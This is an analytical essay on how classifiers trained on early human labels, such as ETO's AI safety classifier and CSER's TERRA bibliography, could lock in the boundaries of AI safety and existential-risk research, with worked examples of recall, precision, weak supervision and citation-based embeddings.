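# How relevance classifiers trained on past labels can freeze the boundaries of a young research field

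## Relevance classifiers, recall, and what freezing a field would mean

A relevance classifier is a model that scores how likely a paper is to belong to a topic, usually from its title and abstract. Researchers build one when a literature has grown too large for them to read. The model learns from labels, which are recorded human decisions about which papers are relevant, and gives high scores to new papers that resemble those accepted before. In an old field with a settled vocabulary, this mostly saves time. In a young field, labellers may still disagree about what the field is, and a model trained on their early decisions could keep applying them after the field has changed. Existential-risk research, which studies threats that could end humanity or civilisation, and AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, are both young in this sense. Researchers in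 both fields already use classifiers to find or count papers.

### How much there is to read

Most figures on the reading load come from medicine, where systematic reviews are most common. In a systematic review, reviewers search the literature by a fixed, published method, screen titles and abstracts against inclusion criteria (written rules for what counts as relevant), and read the remaining papers in full. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, gathered 301,871 such reviews from every scientific field, and about 64% of them were medical.

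Reviewers search widely on purpose, so nearly everything they retrieve is irrelevant. Nordmann, Kuhn and Fischer (2026), in *Meta-research on key metrics of preregistered scoping reviews*, examined 891 published scoping reviews, which map a field instead of answering one narrow question. Most concerned health. The average search returned 6,921 records, with a range of 54 to 289,844, and the average review kept 93, or about 1.3% of that average search. The average yield they report is higher, at 5.68%, because they calculate each review's yield after removing duplicates and then average those rates, so a small search counts as much as a huge one.

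Reviews with a narrower question keep a smaller share of the records they screen. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites older medical figures, with a mean yield of 2.94% across 195 registered reviews. Separate field data cited there give a median of 2,928 titles and abstracts per review, of which 8% went on to a full reading and 1% reached the final synthesis. The three recent medical reviews used in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* started with between 1,757 and 21,116 records and kept 0.1% to 1.0% of them.

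*SESR-Eval* (2025) covers the screening decisions of 24 software engineering reviews, in which reviewers marked 12% of papers for inclusion on average. This average describes the title-and-abstract stage, so the comparable medical figure is the 8%, not the 1%. Two of the 24 datasets also contained no excluded papers, which raises the average.

A full systematic review can take up to 2,000 person-hours, according to an estimate that Nordmann and colleagues cite, and screening titles and abstracts is usually the largest part of the work. Yet only three of the 891 reviews they examined reported using a machine to rank the records and then stopping before screening them all. Those three had retrieved an average of about 117,000 records each. Teams seem to rely on a classifier when they can't realistically screen every record themselves. This matters for judging the results, because the choice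 was often between a classifier and a much narrower search.

The available numbers for AI safety cover the size of the field but not the work of screening it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find the field's articles in a very large corpus. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports a total of about 45,000 English-language articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The newer country tables in ETO's *AI safety* list 11,829 articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024, a 21% share, which implies a total of around 56,000, more than anyone would read to decide which ones belong.

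### From labels to a selection

People search a database and use the inclusion criteria to label some of the results as relevant or irrelevant. A program trains a model on these papers until the relevant ones tend to score high and the irrelevant ones tend to score low. The model then scores unlabelled papers. People choose a threshold, the score above which a paper is selected, and usually check the selected papers by hand.

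A medical review of childhood weight programmes, *Assessing the effectiveness of healthy weight interventions in the early years*, illustrates these steps. Two reviewers each screened 6,779 records and settled their disagreements by discussion. They used active learning, in which the model is retrained on new decisions and is used to select the records shown next, and they stopped when new inclusions levelled off. A classifier built from their decisions then gave every remaining record a score from 0 to 100, and the reviewers read everything above 30, a cut-off they chose. A cut-off of 20 would have meant more reading and might have turned up another study or two.

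Papers that score below the threshold generally go unread. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge acknowledges this about TERRA, its living bibliography (a regularly updated list of a field's papers). According to CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, TERRA saves time because people don't look through the publications that the machine has rejected, "correctly or incorrectly".

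The harm done by leaving a paper unread depends on what the classifier is for. In a one-off systematic review, the team trains a model on its own screening decisions, applies it to the remaining papers, and then stops using it. A missed study can distort that review's answer, especially if the review pools numerical results. The protocol for a scoping review of digital health, *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Adherence to Patient-Facing Digital Health Applications*, argues that a few missed studies matter less when the aim is only to map a field. Researchers conduct such reviews in young fields too. *The AI risk repository* (2024), for example, reviewed existing frameworks to build a database and taxonomy of risks from AI.

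A living bibliography is at greater risk of freezing a field's boundaries, because the same model or its successors may filter each month's papers for years, and other researchers start their reading from the resulting list.

An analyst who uses a classifier to count a field's papers can tolerate individual mistakes, provided that wrongly selected and wrongly rejected papers roughly balance and the balance does not shift between years. In horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of new topics, technologies or threats, wrongly selected papers do not make up for missed ones. The papers a scanner most wants are also the least similar to those already collected.

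### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of all relevant papers that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of the papers it selects that are relevant. Lowering the threshold normally raises recall and lowers precision, because the model selects more relevant and irrelevant papers alike. CSER made three versions of a single network this way, which its *Key concepts* describes as aiming at 50%, 75% and 95% recall. Where relevant papers are rare, high recall means reading many irrelevant ones. Kataoka and colleagues tested a language model on five public screening datasets in which 0.5% to 2% of records were relevant. It reached 94% to 100% recall with 2% to 15% precision, so a reviewer checking its selections would read about 7 to 50 abstracts for each relevant one.

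Suppose a field has 200 relevant papers. Of these, 180 are familiar and 20 are unfamiliar, meaning that their wording, methods or citations differ from those of papers already labelled relevant. A tool selects 950 papers, including all 180 familiar ones and 10 of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Relevant papers | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 180 | 180 | 100% |
| Unfamiliar | 20 | 10 | 50% |
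| All | 200 | 190 | 95% |

Precision is 190 out of 950, or 20%. Most review teams would be pleased with these results, even though half of the new work is missing.

Overall recall is the weighted average of recall on familiar and unfamiliar papers, here 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. If unfamiliar papers make up a share *u* of the relevant ones and overall recall is *R*, recall among the unfamiliar papers is at least 1 − (1 − *R*)/*u*, which guarantees nothing when it is zero or negative. With *R* at 95% and *u* at 10%, the minimum is 50%, so the example is the worst case for those figures. With *u* at 5%, a tool can miss every unfamiliar paper and still reach 95% overall recall. In the example, overall recall would also be 95% if all ten missed papers were familiar ones.

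Measured recall also depends on the labellers' idea of the field. Under CSER's definition, recall is the share of the publications participants judged relevant that the classifier also picked. This is the only practical way to measure it, since nobody has a list of the truly relevant papers. But suppose the labellers had been working from an older idea of the field and had marked all 20 unfamiliar papers irrelevant. Measured recall would then be 180 out of 180, and the ten unfamiliar papers that the classifier did find would count as errors against its precision.

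### Three claims inside "freezing"

Freezing here means that there is a lasting loss of unfamiliar papers, that later labels pass this loss on, and that the loss therefore keeps an old definition in force. Any of these three claims could fail while the others hold.

One is that papers are lost. To test this, someone has to read a whole pile of papers by hand, or a random sample of it, and compare their selection with the machine's. People miss papers too, so the comparison needs a baseline. *Parents’ experiences of family-based physical activity interventions*, a health review, cites an estimate that human screeners overlook about 10% of relevant records. If that is right, the tool in the example loses fewer papers than a person would.

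Searches also miss papers, which the classifier then never scores. Achkar and colleagues reran simplified versions of about 21,000 published search strategies in one open index and compared the results with the works that each review cited. The searches recovered 24.5% of the cited works when a full query was available and 18% when only keywords were, with a precision of about 1.5%. Real searches do better, since the simplified queries had lost many refinements and reference lists include background reading that no search was meant to find. Still, keywords also come from someone's earlier idea of the topic, and papers missed by the search should not be counted as classifier errors.

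An overall recall figure cannot support the separate claim that the classifier mainly misses unfamiliar papers. Testing that claim requires sorting the relevant papers into familiar and unfamiliar ones, then reporting recall for each group. The sorting has to be done without looking at the classifier's scores, or "unfamiliar" will come to mean "whatever the classifier missed". The groups will usually be small, which makes the estimates imprecise. For example, finding 10 of 20 papers is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true recall anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If the losses are spread evenly, the bibliography is incomplete but includes familiar and unfamiliar papers in roughly the right proportions.

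The remaining claim is that the loss carries over into the labels that train the next model and into what people take the field to be. Only evidence collected over time can settle this. For the labels, the question is whether new training papers come only from the classifier's own selections or also from outside them. Evidence about people's beliefs is harder to get. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, a guideline for AI-assisted reviews, write that systematic reviews "define what counts as the current state of the art" for researchers, policymakers and funders. That is plausible, but they state it as a premise and do not measure it. Researchers also learn what their field contains from colleagues, conferences and citations, so they may still find a paper that a bibliography missed.

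A one-off review can therefore miss half of the unfamiliar papers without freezing the field's boundaries, because nobody trains a classifier on its output. Using a classifier's selections as new training labels, even where this is well documented, would do little harm if the classifier had no particular trouble with unfamiliar papers.

### Boundary-work, and the case for holding still

Sociologists of science have long thought that a field has no natural boundary that would move by itself without machine interference, though the worry about freezing can suggest one. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term boundary-work for the way scientists credit science with selected characteristics to set it apart from something else. In his account, they do this to gain authority and resources, shut out rivals, or protect their independence.

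Gieryn concluded from three cases that the boundaries of science are ambiguous and change over time. In one, John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist campaigning for public support, described science as factual and useful when its rival was religion, and as pure theory when its rival was engineering. In another, anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh excluded phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts, and their leading advocate, George Combe, failed to get a university chair. Yet some phrenological ideas later entered physiological psychology without their advocates. Gieryn expected boundaries between disciplines and specialties to be ambiguous and changeable too, although none of his three cases was about such a boundary.

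Writing inclusion criteria and labelling abstracts is a modest form of boundary-work. Tyndall had to keep making his case in public, where others could answer him, but a classifier keeps applying the boundary in its training labels after people have stopped arguing for it, and perhaps after they have forgotten that it was ever argued over.

A stable boundary can still be useful. Some exclusions are correct, as phrenology's was, and a list that admits everything is of little use. CSER explains that TERRA covers existential risk in general, not the whole literature on each threat, because a catalogue too large to read would have limited value. Stability matters even more for counts over time. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three large machine-learning conferences and found that the safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3%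 in 2026. It used the same definitions for every year. If they had widened along the way, nobody could tell how much of the rise was new research and how much was relabelling.

Moghaddam and Alipour make a similar point about single reviews. They want people to use AI to explore alternative framings at the start, then fix the conceptual boundaries in their own words. They argue that if the question drifts while the team is adjusting its prompts, no one can interpret the machine's performance or audit the review. They allow amendments to the protocol, each with a date and a reason. A boundary kept this way can stay in place for years, and people can still decide to move it. A boundary would be frozen if it stayed in place because the papers that might have persuaded someone to move it never reached a reader.

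## How a disputed definition becomes a set of training labels

When ETO built its AI safety classifier in 2023, the field had no journal of its own, no category in the main paper repositories and no agreed definition. ETO's staff wrote their own definition, used it to label a few thousand papers, and trained a model to imitate people applying it. They made debatable choices at each step.

### ETO's definition and its exclusions

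ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world use with minimal adverse side effects. It made the definition "broad by design" to fit many plausible ideas of the field. The definition covers robustness (whether a system copes with noisy, unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values and intentions, monitoring and control, and testing where people use the system. Some governance and user training also counts, if it affects how a deployed system behaves.

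Safety has to be a paper's main subject, and the connection has to be direct. A paper arguing that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory, and that developers should therefore favour it, probably falls outside. A paper on methods for making a system follow utilitarian values probably falls inside. ETO also tells annotators to leave out, or to be slow to accept, several kinds of work:

- research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research
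- indirect effects on society, such as the possibility that widespread AI eventually destabilises some types of government
- most public policy research, even if it discusses AI safety, because it usually concerns other people's incentives
- arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean, most privacy-preserving machine learning, and studies of AI safety research itself
- any paper whose argument, subject or relevance to AI is unclear

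These exclusions suit a project that counts work on making deployed systems safe. But they disproportionately affect papers that might change how researchers define the field, because people often propose new directions in agendas or reframings. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) started part of the literature search for *AI Safety for Everyone* from eleven papers they considered highly influential in AI safety. Two of these, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, mostly set out problems for others to work on. An annotator following ETO's guidance would probably have rejected *Research Priorities* and hesitated over *Concrete Problems*. The rule about unclear papers also works against unfamiliar ones, because annotators are more likely to be unsure about a paper unlike any already in the field.

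### What the annotators agreed on

ETO gathered articles that might concern AI safety from its general pool of AI papers and from recent safety-related conferences, workshops and repositories. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its corpus, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of these articles and marked each one relevant or irrelevant. Other researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that runs ETO, independently relabelled 256 of them, and their labels matched the originals 75% of the time.

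Some of that agreement would occur by chance. ETO's accuracy figures, discussed below, imply that about 31% of the annotated articles in its validation set were relevant. Two people who each marked a random 31% of papers relevant would agree on 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the 256 articles contained a similar share of relevant ones, kappa is (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.42. This is conventionally considered moderate agreement, and ETO's staff reached it only after revising the definition through several rounds of trial annotation.

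### From rules to labels

ETO trained its classifier using weak supervision rather than directly on these judgements. In weak supervision, people write rules that label papers automatically, a program combines the rules' output into one label per paper, and a classifier learns from the combined labels. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) introduced the system behind the commercial platform that ETO used. In the paper's user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labelling, and the models' predictive performance was on average 45.5% better than after seven hours of hand labelling. Readers mostly agree on the right answers in the kinds of tasks tested, such as extracting a particular relationship from text.

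ETO's staff combined the 2,806 annotated articles with 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split them into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%). They used the development set to assemble 83 rules, some suggested by the software. Each rule returns "relevant", "irrelevant" or nothing. Sixty-nine of the rules check for a keyword, a text pattern or a time interval in an article's title, abstract, venue or publication year. The other 14 depend on which cluster of similarly worded articles the article belongs to. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision on the development set.

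The program then has to settle conflicts between rules. It can take a simple majority vote, as *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) explains, or estimate how accurate each rule is and weight it accordingly. Snorkel estimates accuracy without any correct labels, from how often the rules agree and disagree. Suppose two rules with an estimated accuracy of 70% mark a paper relevant and one with 90% marks it irrelevant. A majority vote labels it relevant. With weights, and starting from even odds, the odds that it is relevant are (0.7/0.3)² × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.6, which is a probability of 38%. The classifier is then trained on that paper with the label 38% relevant and 62% irrelevant.

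This works if the rules make their mistakes independently. In an extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five rules always return the same answer and are right half the time, while five independent rules are right 99% of the time. A program that assumes all ten are independent rates the first five as 100% accurate and the other five as 50% accurate, because it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Snorkel can detect and correct for correlated rules, but ETO does not report whether it used this feature. On the development set, ETO's rules returned an average of 5.3 votes per article, covered 99% of articles and conflicted on only 10.5%. The low conflict rate could mean that the rules are accurate, or it could result from one team writing most of them from one definition.

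The last step is a logistic regression, which ETO trained on the combined labels. It gives a weight to each feature of a paper and converts the weighted total into a probability of relevance. It is meant to generalise beyond the rules, and this can work well. Ratner and colleagues describe a sentence reporting muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium that none of their 33 rules labelled. A neural network trained on the rules' labels still correctly classified the sentence as linking the drug to the disease. Similarly, a paper without any of ETO's keywords can get a high score if its other words tend to appear alongside those keywords.

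### How the rules carry 2023 into the model

A classifier trained on labels from a keyword rule can learn the rule itself. In *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, Dong, Wang and Shang (2023) labelled documents by keyword alone, so that a review containing "happy" counted as positive, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier became overconfident about any text that contained a keyword. When they instead placed the same number of wrong labels at random, the classifier's confidence was a good guide to which labels were correct. The pattern of the errors therefore mattered more than their number. Deleting the keywords from the training texts fixed much of the problem, and on one newspaper dataset with 26 topics it improved results by about 20% on one measure and 40% on another.

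ETO's classifier should have less of this bias than Dong and colleagues' did, because it learned from dozens of rules and no single keyword decided many labels. But ETO doesn't mention deleting keywords before training, and its rules drew on a shared vocabulary. Dong and colleagues measured a bias towards texts that contain the keywords. The same learned association would put a relevant paper that uses newer words at a disadvantage, although they did not test that.

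The 74% requirement narrows the vocabulary further. If the annotated articles fell evenly across ETO's split, the development set held about 420 of them, around 130 of which were relevant. Nobody could test a term that had not yet appeared in those articles, and a term that appeared only once or twice could pass or fail by chance. A broad word could fail because most AI researchers in 2023 used it for something else. "Alignment", for instance, also means matching up sequences, or images with captions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", added papers by following citations, and kept 383 of 2,783, or about 14%, after reading.

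Date rules affect new papers only indirectly, because only the regression runs on new papers. A rule that favours recent years raises the labels of training papers from those years, and the regression then learns to treat vocabulary common at the time as a sign of safety research. ETO has published neither its rules nor its regression's features, so the size of this effect is unknown.

For a young field, this method has an advantage over hand labelling because the boundary is easier to find and change. Anyone with access can read 83 rules, but nobody can see where the boundary is by looking at 2,806 separate judgements. *Snorkel* notes that definitions often change during a project and force teams to relabel their data. With rules, a team can edit a few lines and generate new labels in an afternoon. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) makes the same point about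 readable rules and presents a method for repairing those that produce wrong labels. The old boundary stays in place, however, unless someone goes back to the rules and changes them.

### What 73% precision and 80% recall are measured against

ETO reports that its classifier reached 73.1% precision and 79.8% recall on the validation set. ETO's own staff labelled that set, so both figures measure how well the classifier reproduces their judgements.

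The classifier reproduces the ETO staff's labels better than other CSET researchers did. ETO also reports two F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number: 76.3% for relevant articles and an average of 82.5% over relevant and irrelevant ones. Together with the two earlier figures, these scores imply that about 31% of the validation articles were relevant and that the classifier agreed with the staff on about 85% of them all. The other CSET researchers agreed with the staff on 75% of a different sample. Those 256 double-labelled articles may have been harder, so the real gap could be smaller. But the model seems to have learned one team's reading of the definition, including some decisions that other people at the same institution would have made differently.

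The decimal places also overstate how precise the figures are. With about 130 relevant articles in the validation set, a measured recall of 80% is compatible with a true recall of about 72% to 86%.

Precision is even harder to extrapolate to the whole literature. On the validation set, the classifier accepted about 13% of the irrelevant articles. Its rate across all AI research must be much lower, because it selects only about 2% of that literature. The annotated pool must have contained many irrelevant articles that resembled relevant ones, as one would expect from a collection of articles that might concern AI safety. In the full corpus, irrelevant articles are easier to reject, but relevant ones are much rarer, so actual precision could be higher or lower than 73%.

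The safety classifier's recall also leaves out papers lost at an earlier stage, because ETO measured it on articles it had already gathered as candidates. ETO counts an article as AI safety research only if a separate classifier has already tagged it as AI research. That classifier learned from the subject tags that authors and editors assign on a preprint server, and it could miss a safety paper from law or philosophy.

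### Has ETO retrained it?

On 19 May 2023 ETO launched the Research Almanac, the tool that displays its AI safety figures, and added several new subjects to its corpus. The corpus change log has three later entries. In November 2023 ETO updated its data sources and its classifiers for academic disciplines. In December 2024 it added new subjects. In October 2025 it updated its data sources, its fields of study and the model that matches organisations' names. The Almanac's own change log, in ETO's *Documentation*, has one entry after the launch, for the November 2023 data update.

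None of these entries mentions the AI safety classifier. Both logs list only major changes, so ETO could have made a smaller adjustment without recording it, but other sources also give no sign of an update. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, a CSET brief by Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), describes an update to the general AI classifier and lists AI safety only among the existing ones. When ETO added chip design and language models as topics, it used prompts to a language model for them, but ETO's *New features* still gave weak supervision as the method for AI safety. Aiken and colleagues also warn that keyword searches "run the risk of going stale", which applies to some degree to a classifier trained largely on keyword rules.

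New articles normally enter the corpus every week. The available evidence suggests that for more than three years, ETO has used a model built from the vocabulary of early 2023 to select the ones about AI safety. ETO describes no step that turns its selections into new labels. If an old boundary has persisted here, it has done so without a feedback loop, because nobody has revisited the rules.

### Other ways to draw the boundary of AI safety

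ETO warns that readers who care most about the longer-term dangers of AI may have a different body of research in mind. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the field's public image has moved too far towards those readers' view. They argue that treating AI safety as a project about existential risk shuts out researchers who approach safety from other directions, and leads people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures. They support a broader view of the field with a review of mostly peer-reviewed work, in which the largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data and only a few directly discussed existential risk.

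Their search method explains part of that result. One of their three search stems was "robust", which brings in work on noisy data, although they kept a paper only if its stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and they acknowledge that this leaves out much of the work on preprint servers and online forums, where many people worried about existential risk publish. They ran their final query on 1 November 2023 and say that the review describes the field as of that date. The review shows that a large technical literature on safe AI exists outside the existential-risk debate, but it can't show what share of the whole field that literature makes up.

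Their criteria and ETO's are both broad, but they disagree about whole categories of paper.

| Kind of work | ETO | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to noisy data | Counts | Counts, and is the largest group |
| Research agendas | Ordinarily excluded | Included among the starting papers |
| Philosophy of value alignment | Excluded if it argues about what the values should be | Counts |
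| Privacy | Mostly excluded | Counts for some risks |
| Work on one narrow application | Can count | Excluded unless it has wider lessons |
| Preprints | Count | Only if found by following citations |

A classifier trained on either set of labels could score well against that set and poorly against the other. ETO's definition covers robustness and bias broadly but restricts agendas, policy and long-run social effects, which are prominent in writing on existential risk. So a broad definition can still leave out much of what one part of the field considers central.

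### Who defines existential risk

People labelling papers for an existential-risk bibliography have to decide what an existential risk is, and researchers disagree about that for moral as well as practical reasons. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose. In a revised version (2024), they trace its standard definitions to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted as existential any risk of extinction or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential for desirable development. They say this builds in a "techno-utopian" view that the future's value lies in vast numbers of technologically enhanced people. On Bostrom's account, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technical progress would both be existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most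 people would group the two together.

Later definitions refer more neutrally to lost "potential" or "expected value". Cremer and Kemp reply that someone still has to decide what counts as potential before anyone can say what threatens it, and that vague wording hides the choice. Most important for labelling, they also object that the definitions set no thresholds for the severity of the loss, the chance that it is permanent, or the probability of the event. A verdict then depends on whether the judge shares the author's assumptions. Two careful annotators could follow the same criteria and label the same paper differently, and the people who assess papers for TERRA do disagree.

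They propose studying the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of what makes a future good or bad. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that authors use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes that "existential risk" should mainly mean the risk of human extinction, which would be much easier to label.

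But this definition leaves out cases many researchers consider central. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three: a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support. Greaves also points out that not every extinction is an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually in any case, so only premature extinction can count, and even that need not count if equally intelligent and sentient successors replace us. Greaves favours defining an existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which covers these cases but brings back the vagueness that Cremer and Kemp object to.

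Under Greaves's definition, an annotator would label a paper on how surveillance technology could make a dictatorship permanent as relevant, but under an extinction-only definition the same paper would be irrelevant. A paper on moderate volcanic eruptions that disrupt critical infrastructure is borderline under the standard definitions, but Cremer and Kemp would want it included, because they think ordinary hazards can combine into global catastrophes.

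Cremer and Kemp also ask who gets to choose. In a forum post about the paper's reception, also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. This is one side's account of private conversations. Several funders replied publicly that such criticism would not count against anyone, and one offered to fund more of it. Other readers thought the paper deserved its hard reception because it took on too much at once, asserted parts of its case with only a citation or two, and ignored the replies that defenders of the standard approach would give. Some reviewers had told Cremer and Kemp that no dominant techno-utopian approach existed. These criticisms bear on whether one school controls the field, but they do little to answer the complaint that its definitions are too vague to apply consistently.

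### A fixed definition does not require a fixed classifier

ETO wanted a definition specific enough for people to apply consistently. Keeping that definition fixed also helps make counts comparable from year to year, but it doesn't require keeping the same classifier. ETO could label a sample of recent papers by its 2023 definition, add rules for the words those papers use, retrain the model and rerun it on every year in the corpus. The counts would still be comparable across years because one model would have produced them all. Published figures for past years would change, which is awkward for anyone who has cited them, but running the old and new models side by side would show by how much. The old model keeps counts comparable only if its error rates stay the same as the literature changes.

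Relabelling has its own risk, because people can apply the same definition differently. ETO's staff and their CSET colleagues worked from the same text at about the same time and still disagreed on a quarter of the papers. A new team in 2026 could unintentionally shift the boundary by reading the old definition in its own way. To distinguish this shift from real change in the field, the team would also have to relabel some of the 2023 papers.

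## How the model scores new papers by their likeness to old ones

The logistic regression that ETO used is one of the simplest ways to turn labels into scores, and its arithmetic shows how a relevant paper can end up with a low score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature of the paper, for example 1 if a particular word appears in the abstract and 0 if it doesn't. Each *w* is the weight of that feature, and *b*, the bias, is the total for a paper with none of the features. Training on the labels sets the weights and the bias.

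### A classifier that reads words

Suppose training on a set of AI safety abstracts produces a bias of −2, a weight of +3 for "alignment" and a weight of +1.5 for "reward". Any word that never appeared in those abstracts effectively has a weight of 0.

| Words in the abstract | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "alignment" and "reward" | −2 + 3 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| "alignment" only | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 |
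| "reward" only | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| neither | −2 | 0.12 |

A relevant paper written entirely in new words belongs in the last row, and so does a paper on crop rotation. The classifier has no information that separates them, so any threshold low enough to admit the new paper also admits the one on crops.

Few papers are that unfamiliar. Someone starting a new line of safety research will usually mention the old one, and a single use of the word "alignment" raises the score to 0.73, however many new words surround it. The papers most at risk of a low score come from people who reached the same problem from another discipline and never learned the field's vocabulary.

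Weights can also be negative. If the irrelevant training papers often contained "verification" (mathematical proof that a system will behave as specified), training might give that word a weight of −1.5. A paper with both "alignment" and "verification" would then score 0.38 instead of 0.73, whereas an unseen word would leave the score unchanged. The people who choose the irrelevant examples therefore help decide where the boundary falls.

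### From words to embeddings

A classifier can handle words that were absent from its training papers by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. The logistic regression formula stays the same, but its features are now these numbers. Even a paper full of new words gets a complete list, because the language model has learned from a large body of other writing which words occur in similar contexts. A paper about AI systems that "scheme" could get an embedding close to those of papers about "deceptive" systems, even if no labelled paper used the newer word.

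What counts as similar depends on how people trained the embedding model. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, trained a model for scientific papers on citations. Each training example had three papers: a query paper Q, a paper P⁺ that Q cites, and a paper P⁻ that it doesn't. The training program penalised the model by

penalty = max(*d*(Q, P⁺) − *d*(Q, P⁻) + 1, 0)

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings. If the cited paper is at distance 3 and the uncited one at 3.4, the penalty is 0.6, and the program adjusts the model to bring the cited paper closer or push the uncited one away. The penalty disappears once the uncited paper is at least 1 farther off. The team used about 684,000 of these triples. In two of every five, the uncited paper was a "hard negative", which Q did not cite but one of Q's references did. Such papers tend to be on related subjects, so the model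 had to learn finer distinctions than the one between, say, AI and chemistry.

SPECTER needs only a title and abstract, so it can place a new paper among older ones before anyone has cited it. Across tests of topic classification, citation prediction and recommendation, it averaged 80.0 out of 100, against 59.6 for the language model it started from. Most of that gain came from the tests of predicting citations and readers' behaviour. The gain was only 2.3 points on general science and 5.7 on medicine when sorting papers by topic, which is the task closest to a relevance classifier's.

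A model trained this way bases likeness partly on who has cited whom. If two groups work on the same problem without citing each other, the citation data does not lead training to place their papers closer together. Research on AI safety and on AI ethics may be an example. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people from the same camp. This evidence is indirect because researchers cite many people they would never write with. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they considered citations noisier.

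Citations are also an incomplete record of which papers belong together. *Reconnecting Fragmented Citation Networks with Semantic Augmentation* (2026) treats citation networks as only an approximation of how science is organised and uses text similarity to compare papers that have no citation link. *Citation importance-aware document representation learning for large-scale science mapping* (2025) presents another embedding trained on citations and lists its reliance on direct citations alone as a limitation. It suggests also considering whether later papers cite two works together and whether the two works share references.

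Citation training does not make embeddings follow citation patterns very closely. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (Yoo, 2026) used citation links to group papers into sub-fields and, within these, into narrower research agendas. It then examined the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1.6 million papers under four embedding models. With the best models, about 52% of these neighbours were in the same sub-field as the original paper, but only 21% were in the same agenda. SPECTER2, the successor to SPECTER introduced in *SciRepEval* (Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2022), was trained on citations but had the lowest figures, 45% and 15%. SPECTER2 did somewhat better in computer science, at 54% and 23%. Yoo's groups come from an algorithm, and a different grouping would change these numbers. Still, a typical neighbour was on the right general topic but belonged to a different line of work. For one paper on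 the ultraviolet spectra of a type of young star, all ten neighbours concerned the same stars, but nine belonged to other research programmes, such as X-ray observation.

This coarseness can help some unfamiliar papers. If an embedding barely distinguishes the agendas within a sub-field, it will place papers on a new agenda close to the old ones, and a classifier will probably accept them. Relevant work that begins in a different sub-field is more likely to be rejected.

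### The 2022 alignment classifier

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) used SPECTER to expand a collection of research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, they gathered 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers publish. Many of the lists used to build the collection dated from 2020 or earlier, so the number of arXiv papers falsely appeared to fall steeply after 2019, even as the number of posts kept rising. The team trained a classifier to find the missing papers.

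Their positive examples, the papers labelled relevant, were the 707 arXiv papers. They started their list with Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI, and added papers from two other bibliographies, an alignment newsletter and their own searches. In a forum post about the project, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* (2022), they say they were "very conservative" at this stage to avoid false positives. Their negative examples were the 1,679 arXiv papers that the 707 cite and that were not on the list.

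The team computed a SPECTER embedding for each paper, trained a logistic regression on 80% of the papers and tested it on the remaining 20%. They report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant paper scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1. Here, the cited (irrelevant) paper outscored the alignment (relevant) paper in a quarter of such pairs. With only about 140 alignment papers in the test set, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80.

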